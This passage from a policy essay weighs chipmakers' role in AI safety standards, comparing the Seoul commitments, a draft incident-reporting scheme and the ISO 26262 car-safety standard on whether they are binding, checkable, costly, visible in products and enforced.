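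Aija Leiponen (2008) found that companies active in outside industry groups had more influence in the main committee for mobile phone standards. If the same is true of AI, the quieter memberships of AMD, Intel and Arm may matter more than they seem. Timothy Simcoe (2012) linked a slowdown in the IETF's standards between 1993 and 2003 to conflict between the commercial interests that arrived as the internet became a business. But both studies concern compatibility and patents, and nobody seems to have done similar research on safety standards for AI hardware.

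One argument for chipmakers' participation is that a standard needs the engineers who build the systems. Without them, a committee might require a self-test that no chip could run, or one that every chip could pass without becoming safer. Intel's engineers helped write SPDM, the attestation specification, and probably no one else could have supplied their knowledge of Intel's hardware. The Seoul commitments also call on signatories to contribute to best practice and international standards on AI risk, according to ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), so a signatory that stayed away from the committees could be accused of breaking its commitment.

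This reply convinces me that chipmakers should take part, but not that they should hold most of the seats. A company with thousands of engineers can send one to every meeting for three years, but a consumer group with ten employees can't. The European Union already funds groups representing consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment to take part in standards work. Committees could also publish who proposed each major change. SPDM's list of contributors is a start, but it doesn't link them to particular clauses.

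### Five questions for three schemes

Chipmakers take part in very different schemes, so a single grade would hide most of what matters. The table instead uses five questions written for this reference, not an established rubric. The answers apply to chipmakers, not to AI companies in general.

| Question | Seoul commitments | SAFE, the alliance's draft incident-reporting rules | ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for cars |
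|---|---|---|---|
| Is it binding? | No, though some laws now require similar policies from large developers | No | Not by American law, but a carmaker can put it in a contract |
| Can outsiders check compliance? | They can check what a company publishes, but not what it does | Hardly, because the full reports would be confidential | Customers and assessors can; the public usually sees only a certificate |
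| Is it costly for a chipmaker? | Probably not; no figures | Little for chip sales, possibly more for a company that runs agents; no figures | Yes, in engineering time and silicon; few public figures |
| Is it visible in shipped products? | Perhaps in the documents that accompany a model, but not in chips | No | Yes, for example in duplicate cores and safety manuals |
| Do consequences follow a failure? | Low grades and bad publicity | None in the draft | Lost sales, and a weak position in court after a crash |

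The Seoul commitments are becoming slightly more binding because some laws refer to the same kind of safety policy. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, not those that only sell the chips. If a future Nemotron model brought Nvidia under the law, the maximum fine for one violation would equal about 68 seconds of its revenue at the latest quarterly rate.

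Bad publicity doesn't seem to be a strong deterrent either. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. All four receive far more scrutiny for their models than Nvidia does. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) raises the concern that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a lasting replacement. There is no public record of Nvidia pausing or withdrawing a model under its own policy, which could mean that the policy has never been tested or that Nvidia hasn't disclosed such a decision.

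Nvidia says it stores the relevant results of its risk evaluations in model cards, the documents that describe each model's uses and limits. This part of its policy is easy to check, because when Nemotron 4 Super comes out, anyone can read its card to see whether Nvidia gives the model's risk level and explains the choice between MR2, MR4 and MR5.

The answers are weakest for SAFE, but it is by far the newest of the three and still a draft, so there could hardly be evidence of enforcement yet. Its proposed public reports could eventually give outsiders something to check. A fairer test would be whether members have filed any reports by the end of 2027, and whether those reports include incidents that nobody else had discovered.

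ISO 26262 does best, partly because questions about visible products and measurable results favour a standard for physical faults. The public still has to rely on other people's checks. Drivers can't inspect the failure analysis behind a steering chip, and the carmaker, which can, wants to sell the car. Observers also can't easily tell how many crashes the standard has prevented, because carmakers adopted it while they were also adding automatic braking and many other safety features.
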